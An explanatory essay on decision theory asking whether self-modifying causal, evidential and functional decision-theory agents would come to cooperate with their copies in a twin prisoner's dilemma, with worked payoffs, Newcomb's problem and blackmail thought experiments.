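# Would self-modifying agents come to cooperate with their copies in a prisoner's dilemma?

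## What is the twin prisoner's dilemma, and what does it mean to change one's decision procedure?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players are copies who know that they run the same decision procedure, which is the rule or program an agent uses to turn its beliefs and preferences into a choice. They play once, without communicating, and neither player's choice causally affects the other's.

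Philosophers have argued about the twin prisoner's dilemma since 1969. Later writers added the possibility that an agent can rewrite its own decision procedure. Whether such an agent would make itself cooperate with its copies depends on when it does the rewriting and on what each agent can find out about the other.

### Two arguments from one table

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the game small payoffs that keep the arithmetic simple (called "the standard payoffs" below). The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell.

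| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The dominance argument is that defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the twin does, so the agent doesn't need to guess the twin's choice. If the twin cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the twin defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing.

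The symmetry argument is that two copies of one deterministic procedure, facing the same problem with the same information, produce the same output, so one player cannot cooperate while the other defects. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so the agent should cooperate.

The arguments part over whether an agent may hold its twin's choice still while it varies its own. Three decision theories answer that differently.

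Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. A CDT agent treats its twin's choice as out of its hands. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. Nothing the agent does can alter p, so the same p goes into both sums:

- cooperating yields 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- defecting yields 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

The expected payoff from defecting is 1 higher than from cooperating at every value of p, which restates the dominance argument in terms of expected value. Even if the agent is certain that its twin will make the same choice, the calculation has no term for that certainty.

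Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. The twin cooperates with probability 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and the agent cooperates. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the rule as choosing the action with the best "news value". Critics dislike this because an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it.

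Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were selecting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Both twins run the same procedure, so the agent compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, liken an agent and an accurate model of that agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, a comparison that fits twins equally well. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum.

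EDT and FDT agree about the twin prisoner's dilemma but disagree about some other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not compute or predict the agent's choice.

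MacDermott and colleagues trace the quarrel between CDT and FDT over twins to what counts as changing one's policy. If it means altering the physical result of compiling the code in one machine, the twin stays as it was. If it means altering how that code compiles in every case, the twin changes too. Both readings seem coherent, and the ordinary phrase "what I decide" does not choose between them. (What has to hold between two agents before the wider reading applies is a harder matter.)

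### Newcomb's problem and superrationality

Robert Nozick described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in the 1969 paper that introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, but people who take only the opaque box tend to leave with $1,000,000.

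Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. He retold the dilemma so that each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. The only remaining difference from Newcomb's problem is the predictor, which Lewis argued is not essential. The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction, provided that some process occurs that could have served as one. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does, and the most readily available replica is another person in that situation, such as one's fellow prisoner. The standard payoffs fit his scheme exactly, with 1 in place of the thousand and 2 in place of the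 million.

The replica therefore need not be a good one. EDT recommends cooperating, while CDT still recommends defecting, once the agent's confidence that the two players will choose alike (averaged over its two options) passes a threshold. Lewis puts the threshold at 50.05% for his sums of money, and his formula gives 75% for the standard payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein use a figure of 90%, at which, with the standard payoffs, the conditional expected value is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

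Lewis would defect however confident he was that the two choices would match, because the other prisoner would betray him, or not, regardless of what he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, citing the decision theorist Howard Sobel, defends similar reasoning for Newcomb's problem. It argues that even if the predictor is certain to be right, someone who takes one box would still have done better by taking both. A guaranteed match means that neither prisoner can get the extra payoff for defecting alone, but this does not obviously refute an argument about what would have happened had someone chosen differently.

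Philosophers are split on Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. If Lewis was right that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are identical, their views also apply to the twin case. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites work by Hurley and by Bermúdez arguing that the two puzzles differ in significant ways.

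Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted a June 1983 magazine column in which he argued that rational players should cooperate even if they are not copies of each other. He reasoned that if logic alone determines the answer, every ideal reasoner in the same position will reach it, so each should ask which answer is better for all of them to reach. He called reasoners superrational if they take this into account, expect one another to take it into account, and so on. He answered the objection that this amounts to believing in voodoo by pointing out that two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without either influencing the other.

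Hofstadter also checked whether such players would do better by tossing coins. If each cooperates with the same probability q, independently of the other, it is again possible for one to cooperate while the other defects. With the standard payoffs, each player expects 2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q. This is largest when q is 1, so certain cooperation is still best.

Hofstadter tested the idea by inviting twenty friends to play for real money, with each submitting one move that would count against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, and the cooperators he quotes mostly gave reasons other than his. Each defector won $43 and each cooperator $15. The result doesn't weaken the symmetry argument for twins, because that argument assumes the players reason alike, and the friends plainly did not. It does count against Hofstadter's hope that being clever is enough to make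 people reason alike.

### Rewriting as an act

An agent self-modifies when it replaces its decision procedure with another, which it then uses to make later choices. It can weigh the consequences of this act as it would those of any other, but it does so using the procedure it is considering replacing. A CDT agent judges a proposed rewrite by what the rewrite would cause, while an EDT agent judges it by what the rewrite would be evidence for, so the two may disagree about the same rewrite.

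This kind of rewrite doesn't change the agent's preferences. An agent that came to value the sum of both payoffs would no longer face a dilemma, because cooperating would raise that sum from 3 to 4 if the twin cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the twin defects. But the agents considered here still want only their own payoff, and Soares and Fallenstein stress that when such an agent cooperates with its copy, it does so out of self-interest.

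People do something similar when they sign a contract or train themselves into a habit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent a binding commitment to take one box before Newcomb's predictor has made its prediction. The agent would readily accept, because the commitment makes it much more likely that the million will be in the box. Without the commitment, the agent would later take both boxes. A defender of CDT can accept all of this by adopting a view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational.

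A decision procedure is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it would not replace it, given the chance. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection" because a CDT agent that expects to meet its copy can have reason to stop being a CDT agent. Stability depends on the problems the agent expects to face. In a world without copies or predictors, the same agent would have no such reason to change.

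Stability also doesn't show that a procedure is good. Yudkowsky and Soares mention, for another purpose, a rule of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent that follows this rule and has to choose between "keep" and "rewrite" will keep the rule forever.

### Three questions, and three senses of "converge"

The claim that self-modifying agents would cooperate runs together three situations, which need separate answers.

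If an agent rewrites its decision procedure before anyone copies it, the copy inherits the new procedure, so the rewrite causally affects what the copy does. Even under CDT, the agent can therefore compare a payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation with a payoff of 1 from mutual defection.

The copy may instead already exist when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself. Changing one agent then has no causal effect on the other. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if a programmer can alter only one of the two at this stage, the programmer should make it defect. But if both copies can rewrite themselves and both run the same procedure, they will make the same rewrite or both make none. They then face the original dilemma again, with the same four payoffs, except that they choose between "become a cooperator" and "become a defector". Anyone who accepts the dominance argument about moves should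 also accept it about rewrites, and the same holds for the symmetry argument. The ability to self-modify therefore does not help decide between the two arguments in this case.

In the remaining case, each agent can read the other's program before acting, and the two need not be copies. An agent that rewrites its program can then causally affect the other player's choice, because the other player's program can respond to the change. This gives even a CDT agent a reason to care how its code looks. A program that cooperates unconditionally can be exploited by any agent that reads it, so an agent will want a program whose move depends on what it reads. But such programs can be incompatible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player resolves to do the same as the other while the other resolves to do the opposite, so no pair of moves satisfies both.

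"Converge" is also ambiguous. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to one agent's successive self-modifications when they ask whether agents that start with CDT would converge on a good decision procedure. In that sense, an agent converges if it eventually adopts a procedure that it would keep.

Even if every agent eventually stops changing its decision procedure, it does not follow that agents with different starting theories, such as CDT and EDT, would end up with the same one. If their final procedures differed, the agents might not cooperate with each other, even if each cooperates with its own copies.

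The word can also describe a population or a learning process, in which nobody needs to deliberate about decision theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) takes a fixed library of programs that read one another, computes how every pair fares, and examines which equilibria a population reaches under replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. (Its payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, so its totals are not comparable with the standard ones.) Only the programs' shares of the population change, not the programs themselves. An agent's success in such a setting depends on which agents it meets. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), two FDT twins cooperate and outperform two CDT twins, but an FDT agent that meets a CDT agent defects.

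## Would a causal reasoner rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy?

A CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy if given the chance before being copied, but would refuse afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a four-step schedule. At t=1 the agent may rewrite its decision procedure. At t=2 someone copies it. At t=3 the original and the copy may each rewrite themselves, and at t=4 they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other. The agent knows the schedule from the start and throughout cares only about its own payoff.

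### The same agent at t=1 and at t=3

At t=1 the copy has not yet inherited the agent's program, so under CDT the rewrite raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. The agent would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff for the chance to rewrite itself.

If the agent misses the chance and reaches t=3 still using CDT, the dominance argument applies to rewrites as well as moves, so the agent does not rewrite itself. It would even give up as much as 1 in payoff to stop an engineer from making the change, although at t=1 it would have given up as much as 1 to have the change made.

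Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal with the idea of an optimization target, which consists of an agent's preferences plus its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. In CDT, this method holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The agent can affect the twin's program at t=1 but not at t=3, so its optimization target changes even though its preferences don't. At t=1 the agent can foresee that it will later make a choice it now considers bad, and it has the same reason to prevent that as to prevent any other foreseeable loss.

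The philosopher Simon Burgess had already divided Newcomb's problem in a similar way in *The Newcomb problem* (2004). Burgess argues that people can still influence whether the million goes into the box until the predictor has gathered the information for its prediction, so before then they should commit to taking one box. After that point, the evidence favours taking both. Burgess presents these two answers, each right for its own stage, as a resolution of the puzzle. Soares and Fallenstein see much the same pair as a defect, because one agent gives both answers with the same preferences.

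### Why the rewritten agent does not change back

The second chance to rewrite, at t=3, would undo the rewrite at t=1 if the agent had added only one instruction, "cooperate at t=4", and had left CDT in charge of everything else, including later rewrites. At t=3 the agent would use CDT to decide whether to keep the instruction. It would expect its twin, which has the same instruction, to cooperate, so deleting the instruction from its own program would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. The twin would reason in the same way, so both would delete the instruction and defect.

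A CDT agent can foresee this too, so at t=1 it also replaces the part of itself that decides about rewriting. In Soares and Fallenstein's account, it makes itself choose "forevermore" by what would have been best according to a causal comparison made at t=1. When the new agent considers changing back at t=3, it therefore evaluates changing back as a policy (a plan that assigns an act to every observation it might make) chosen at t=1. Both successors would have inherited that policy, so it leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 1. A policy of not changing back leads to a payoff of 2, so neither the agent nor its twin changes back.

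*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two senses in which an agent might be able to bind itself. The first is resolve, meaning that the agent always carries out the plans it makes. Resolve doesn't help a CDT agent. If its plan agrees with CDT, it would have acted that way anyway, and if it carries out a plan that CDT rejects, it isn't a CDT agent. The second is an extra option, an act available now that leads to the same outcome as following some plan to the end. This does help, and the rewrite at t=1 provides it. CDT can recommend the rewrite as an act, and afterwards the agent no longer follows CDT, so it has no CDT-based reason to reverse the decision.

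### When the program can tell the original from the copy

The payoff of 2 also depends on both successors making the same move. As an illustration, suppose that copying gives the original the serial number 1 and the copy the serial number 2, and that the program can read this number. At t=1 the agent can then write a different instruction for each successor.

| Plan installed at t=1 | Original gets | Copy gets | Average |
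|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Original defects, copy cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the agent cares at t=1 only about the original's payoff, its best choice is the exploitative plan in the bottom row, which gives the original 3, compared with 2 under mutual cooperation. CDT recommends this plan because installing it causes the copy to cooperate, which is also why it recommended cooperation in the version without serial numbers. If the agent weighs both successors equally, the exploitative plan is worth 1.5, so the agent installs mutual cooperation, which is worth 2. More generally, if the agent gives the original's payoff a weight of w and the copy's a weight of 1 − w, the exploitative plan is worth 3w, which is more than 2 when w is above two thirds.

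Saying that the agent wants a high payoff "for itself" doesn't determine w. The phrase is clear enough while there is only one agent, but after the copying, two agents remember having been that one, and each would call its own payoff "mine". Soares and Fallenstein don't need to specify w because their two successors always get equal payoffs, so every choice of w gives the same answer.

The exploitative plan also relies more on the rewrite being binding. A copy that inherits the wish for a high payoff of its own, and can still change itself at t=3, would delete its instruction to cooperate and defect, getting 1 against the original instead of 0. The plan works only if the copy can't do this. The original needs no binding, since it would defect anyway. An agent that cared only about the original would therefore prefer a rewrite that binds the copy alone.

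Soares addresses the problem in an aside in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (Soares, 2014). He describes a "mirror token trade" in which a person and their clone sit in a red room and a green room. Each has a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player, and must decide whether to give it away. The payoffs are the standard ones multiplied by $100. But the colour of the room could distinguish the players, as a serial number would. If both ran a program that kept the token in the red room and gave it away in the green one, the player in the red room would earn $300 and the other would earn nothing. Soares concedes that the game is not perfectly symmetrical, and suggests that anyone bothered by this imagine writing a deterministic program that can't distinguish red from green. That is a fair stipulation for a puzzle about identical players. However, an agent copied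 more realistically could probably find some difference to exploit, and then what it installs at t=1 would depend on how much it cares about the copy.

The case for rewriting also depends on which version of the agent is copied. Suppose the copier works at t=2 from a backup it saved the night before t=1. The twin will then be an unmodified CDT agent whatever the original does, and an original that turned itself into a cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. So the case for rewriting at t=1 requires that the copy inherit the change and that the change bind both successors. It also requires either that the successors cannot tell which of them is the original, or that the agent cares enough about both.

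### What the agent turns into

Son-of-CDT is the usual name for the procedure a CDT agent would install in itself if it could choose any. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, places it between CDT and theories that respect every logical correlation, meaning a link between two choices that holds because both come from the same or similar computation. Son-of-CDT acts as if it controlled whatever is logically correlated with its choices, as long as that thing is causally downstream of Son-of-CDT's creation. It treats everything else as CDT would.

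Arbital illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines the new agent and then fills the boxes, Son-of-CDT takes one box. If the predictor instead examined the parent, worked out what successor the parent would write, and filled the boxes on that basis, Son-of-CDT takes both. The predictor may be equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it got its information about the agent before the rewrite.

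The rule has odd results for twins. Suppose a CDT agent misses its chance at t=1, and at t=3 each twin installs Son-of-CDT to handle later problems. At t=4 they run identical programs and know it, but both defect because the link between them predates their rewrites. If somebody then copies one of these agents at t=5 and has it play against the new copy, those two cooperate. The same program therefore defects against one exact duplicate and cooperates with another, solely because of when each duplicate was made.

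According to Arbital, if Son-of-CDT writes further agents, all of them will still treat the moment the original CDT agent first wrote code as special. This follows from how the agent judged rewrites at t=1, because a successor that started from a later date would ignore links that the earlier agent wanted it to respect.

This describes how Son-of-CDT behaves when other agents respond only to what it would do. In worlds where they respond to something else, a CDT agent might install a very different program. If it expected to meet a rich eccentric who rewards agents for choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, it might install a rule to choose that option. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives the million to agents it believes are disposed to take both boxes. A CDT agent that expected only this demon would have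 no reason to change. "Son-of-CDT" is thus best understood as a name for whatever program a CDT agent would install, which might differ between two CDT agents with different expectations.

### Retro Blackmail

In the backup example, a twin ran the agent's old program. Soares and Fallenstein base their main objection to Son-of-CDT on a case where a blackmailer has the old program.

They begin with a simpler case. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, who is honest and very good at predicting such agents from their source code, has developed a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing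 at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not have made the demand of an agent that would refuse.

If a CDT agent could rewrite itself before the researcher got hold of its code, it would make itself refuse the blackmail, and it would pay for the chance to do so. This is the same choice the agent faced at t=1, but with a blackmailer instead of a twin.

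In the Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher knows this. The researcher therefore has to work out whether an agent that began with the original code would rewrite itself to refuse. We will call this change "the patch". The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

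| | Researcher predicts the patch | Researcher predicts no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the patch | 0 | 150 |
| Agent leaves the patch | 0 | 100 |

Nothing the agent does now can alter the original code or what the researcher infers from it, so a CDT agent treats the column as fixed. In the left column the patch makes no difference. In the right column it turns a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. If the agent gives the right column a probability of r, it expects to lose $150r million with the patch and $100r million without it, so it expects the patch to add $50r million to its losses. Soares and Fallenstein point out that r could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. The agent would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch, because $49 million plus the $100 million ransom is less than $150 million.

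But if the researcher predicts correctly, only two of the four cells can occur. Agents that take the patch lose nothing, and agents that leave it lose $100 million. The researcher's model of the original agent is related to the real agent as one twin is to the other, and the CDT agent makes the same mistake, if it is one, as at t=3.

This holds even if the researcher sometimes predicts wrongly. As a rough calculation, suppose the researcher predicts either kind of agent correctly with probability a and always acts on the prediction. Agents that take the patch then lose 150(1 − a) on average, and agents that leave it lose 100a. Those that take it lose less on average whenever a is above 0.6.

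Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that started with CDT would turn down the patch even before the researcher steals anything. A future blackmailer may look at the agent's original program, which is already in the agent's past by the time it can think about the matter. A version of CDT that picks the best policy and sticks to it, instead of choosing single acts, refuses to pay in the simpler blackmail case. It still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the researcher's model of the original program as independent of its own choice.

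This is why they conclude that self-modifying CDT agents would not converge on a satisfactory decision procedure. They argue that an agent has reason to get better at meeting the standard it already uses but no reason to replace that standard, so a designer can't count on an intelligent machine to repair any faults in its own way of deciding. A CDT agent does eventually stop rewriting itself, but under its final procedure it pays a blackmailer who would have left a different kind of agent alone.

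This conclusion makes two claims, and the argument supports the first better than the second. The first is that CDT leads to Son-of-CDT, and not to a theory that respects all logical correlations. This follows fairly directly from what CDT is, and a defender of CDT could accept it without embarrassment. The second is that this end point is unsatisfactory, which depends on whether paying the retro-blackmailer is a mistake. Anyone who endorses the verdict at t=3 will deny that paying is a mistake.

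### Does the flaw last only until the first rewrite?

Some defenders of CDT have offered a more practical reply in online debates. They grant that an agent does badly in certain dilemmas while it runs CDT, but argue that an agent that can rewrite itself will soon replace CDT with a better program, chosen as the best available way to get what it wants from then on. The weakness then affects only the short period between the agent's creation and its first rewrite. On this view, there is little to gain from working out a better theory in advance, since the CDT agent will make nearly all of the improvement itself.

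The critics answer that the outcome depends on whether the dilemma began before the rewrite, even if only shortly before. An agent that already faces its twin when it comes into existence is in the same position as the agent at t=3. It may have unlimited time to redesign itself before it plays, but it will still defect, because no change it makes to its own program ever affects the twin's. Its successors inherit its starting date, so they will keep the flaw and defect too for as long as the dilemma lasts.

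In one example from these debates, two civilisations each build an AI system, so far apart that neither could have influenced the other. The two systems expand, meet in the middle, and have to play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that their programs turn out to be alike, and that neither can inspect the other's. Neither agent ever had a t=1, because binding itself would not have affected the other however early it did so. A CDT agent would therefore see no reason to become a cooperator, and neither would anything it builds.

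How much this matters depends on how common such dilemmas are. Some critics think that everyone is born into one. If the universe is big enough to contain many agents that reason similarly but can never interact, each might gain if they all took one another's values into account, and no CDT agent or descendant of one would join in. The defenders reply that nobody's choices affect places beyond their causal reach, so a CDT agent loses nothing there that it could have had. This brings the two sides back to the dominance and symmetry arguments. The reply that the flaw is brief has force for those who expect few dilemmas of this kind, but it can't persuade someone who thinks the most important ones are already under way.

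The two sides have also argued about bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder has visibly committed to reject anything less than $9.99. A CDT proposer would rather have one cent than nothing, so it offers $9.99. Critics of CDT claim that such a responder could also get $9.99 from the CDT agent's successors. The agent would take the responder's policy as given when designing a successor, so it would build one that also settles for a cent.

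Sceptics ask how the responder would know whom to treat like this. If a "successor of CDT" is any agent that exists partly because of an earlier CDT agent's choices, then nearly everyone is one, because causal reasoners have been around for so long, and the responder would have to bully them all. Under a narrower definition, a successor could hide its ancestry or make it hard to establish. This seems a good objection to the claim that Son-of-CDT would lose every negotiation. It is weaker against Retro Blackmail, which stipulates that the researcher has the original code and knows whose it is. How badly an agent suffers for having started with CDT depends partly on how much others can find out about its past.

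### Theories that do not recommend themselves

The idea that a decision theory might imply that one should not use it is older than these examples. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so a method can be applied to that choice too. He called a method self-recommending for a given series if applying it in this way leads to choosing that same method.

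Meacham turned this into a definition. A comprehensive strategy assigns an available act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's beliefs, preferences and options. A decision rule is self-recommending relative to a given set of beliefs and preferences if the comprehensive strategies its followers would use are among those the rule ranks highest given those beliefs and preferences.

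Some failures of this test are harmless. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget it before betting, will think it better to adopt the strategy "always bet on heads" than to follow decision theory later. The problem is the person's memory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, to keep their preferences, and to follow the rule almost without fail. Even for these agents, CDT doesn't always recommend itself. Neither does EDT, though showing this takes a different example.

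Meacham's example against CDT involves a single agent, Eve, with no copy or predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one after another, all within two minutes. The first is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking each one makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. A rule that made her stop after a hundred pieces would have left her with almost 1. Her choices resemble those of many players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom treats what the others do as fixed, although Eve makes all the choices herself.

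Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that failing this test counts against a theory, and uses the point against many alternatives to expected utility theory. Others have excused some of the failures. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the apple case, argued that it reveals no defect in standard decision theory, only that the ability to bind oneself can be very useful. If Eve could commit herself at the start to taking a hundred pieces, under CDT she should do so.

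Meacham calls the general form of this excuse the Binding Principle, which says that a strange result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects it because a problem with additional options is a different problem. If Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, that shows only that she would have been fine in another situation. He remarks of a similar principle that omniscience would be useful too, but that this doesn't entitle anyone to ignore a rule's bad results for agents who lack it. Similarly, in the twins case, a CDT agent gets 2 if it has a chance to rewrite itself at t=1, but this doesn't answer a complaint about the CDT agent that has no such chance and gets 1.

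Accepting the Binding Principle still leaves a problem, which Meacham described four years before Retro Blackmail appeared in print. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent that can bind itself to anything will still take both boxes and leave with $1,000, because no commitment it makes can affect the prediction. Yet by its own causal standard, it has no better strategy. Meacham finds that once agents can bind themselves, CDT recommends itself in the cases at issue. A theory can therefore recommend itself even though its followers predictably end up poor, and Son-of-CDT seems to be in this position when it pays the retro-blackmailer.

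Meacham also proposes cohesive decision theory, a rule that doesn't require binding. An agent that follows it uses its initial beliefs and preferences to rank comprehensive strategies, then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, whether or not it ever had the opportunity. Such an agent could miss its chance at t=1 and still cooperate at t=4, provided that its initial beliefs date from before the copying and that it treats its strategy as something the copy will inherit. The rule has a causal and an evidential version. The causal version does not help an agent that begins life as one of a pair of twins, because the other twin's choice is beyond its causal influence from the start.

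## Do agents that start from other theories end with the same procedure?

An EDT agent cooperates with its exact twin without rewriting itself, so the four-step schedule gives it almost no reason to change. At t=4 it expects its twin to match whatever it does, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. At t=3, turning itself into a defector would be strong evidence that its twin had done so too, so it expects 1 from that change and 2 from staying as it is. At t=1 it already expects 2 from doing nothing.

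Serial numbers are an exception. At t=1, an EDT agent that cares mainly about the original expects 3 from a plan under which the original defects and the copy cooperates, so it installs that plan, just as a CDT agent would. The two theories agree here because, before the copying, the agent's act causes everything that is correlated with it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT and CDT give the same advice in such cases.

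### A coin and an observation

EDT becomes unstable when agents learn something before they act. In a constructed example, the two copies already exist, and a fair coin will decide which moves first. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing its own. The payoffs are the standard ones.

The second player sees its twin's move before choosing, so its own choice is no longer evidence about that move. Defecting gets it 3 instead of 2 if the twin cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defected, so it defects either way. The first player runs the same program and can work this out, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It defects too, and both get 1.

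Before the coin lands, the agent would prefer to commit to reciprocating, which means cooperating if it moves first and copying its twin's move if it moves second. If both twins do this, each gets 2, which is the best average two identical programs can get. If both cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, one would get 3 and the other 0, for an average of 1.5.

Suppose someone offers each twin this binding after the copying but before the coin toss, and neither can see the other's answer. An EDT agent treats its own acceptance as evidence that its twin accepts too, so it compares 2 with 1 and accepts. A CDT agent treats its twin's answer as fixed, and its expected payoffs are as follows.

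| | Twin has accepted | Twin has declined |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 2 | 0.5 |
| Agent declines | 2.5 | 1 |

An agent that knows its twin has accepted the binding can decline, then get 2 by cooperating if the coin makes it move first, or 3 by defecting if it moves second. An agent that accepts when its twin has declined gets 0 if it moves first and 1 if it moves second, assuming that the unbound twin would open by defecting. Declining is better whether the twin accepts or declines, and it is still better by at least 0.25 if the agent is unsure which the twin has done. The CDT agent therefore declines, its twin does the same, and both get 1, so choosing whether to accept the binding is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

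The CDT agent would have accepted the offer if it had come before the copying, because the copy would have inherited the binding. An EDT agent would accept even after the copying, as long as it had not yet observed its twin's move. Once it had seen its twin cooperate, it too would turn down a binding to reciprocate, because it could get 3 without one.

An EDT agent might also pay not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in one box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand in the other. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, so the predictor almost always leaves the million out. The agent would pay for a blindfold, because it would take only one box if it couldn't see what was in them. If the second player in the coin example were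 known to be wearing a blindfold, the game would be close to the ordinary twin dilemma, in which EDT agents cooperate.

### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein give a second source of instability, the Evidential Blackmail problem, in which paying the blackmailer achieves nothing at all. An artificial agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million if one of two things is true:

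- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the message
- there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay on receiving it

The message explains all this except which of the two is true. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't affect whether the scandal happened.

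An agent that pays when it gets the message loses $100.2 million on average. In the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, it gets the message and pays $100 million. In the other 0.4%, it gets no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. An agent that refuses loses only the $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal, or $0.6 million on average. Before any message arrives, an EDT agent would therefore spend up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

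Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge doesn't act to get good news in this way, because it learns nothing new about itself from its act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this defence fails here, using a version of the case about a termite infestation. An EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly, because it still doesn't know whether there are termites.

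Meacham reports a betting example by Frank Arntzenius in which EDT has the same flaw without a blackmailer. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether its bet will win. EDT favours the Red Sox whichever answer the agent hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before the predictor spoke would commit to betting on the Yankees.

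These cases are better evidence against EDT than Newcomb's problem. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) accepts the old charge that EDT recommends managing the news, but denies that Newcomb's problem shows this, since rival theories such as FDT also recommend taking one box.

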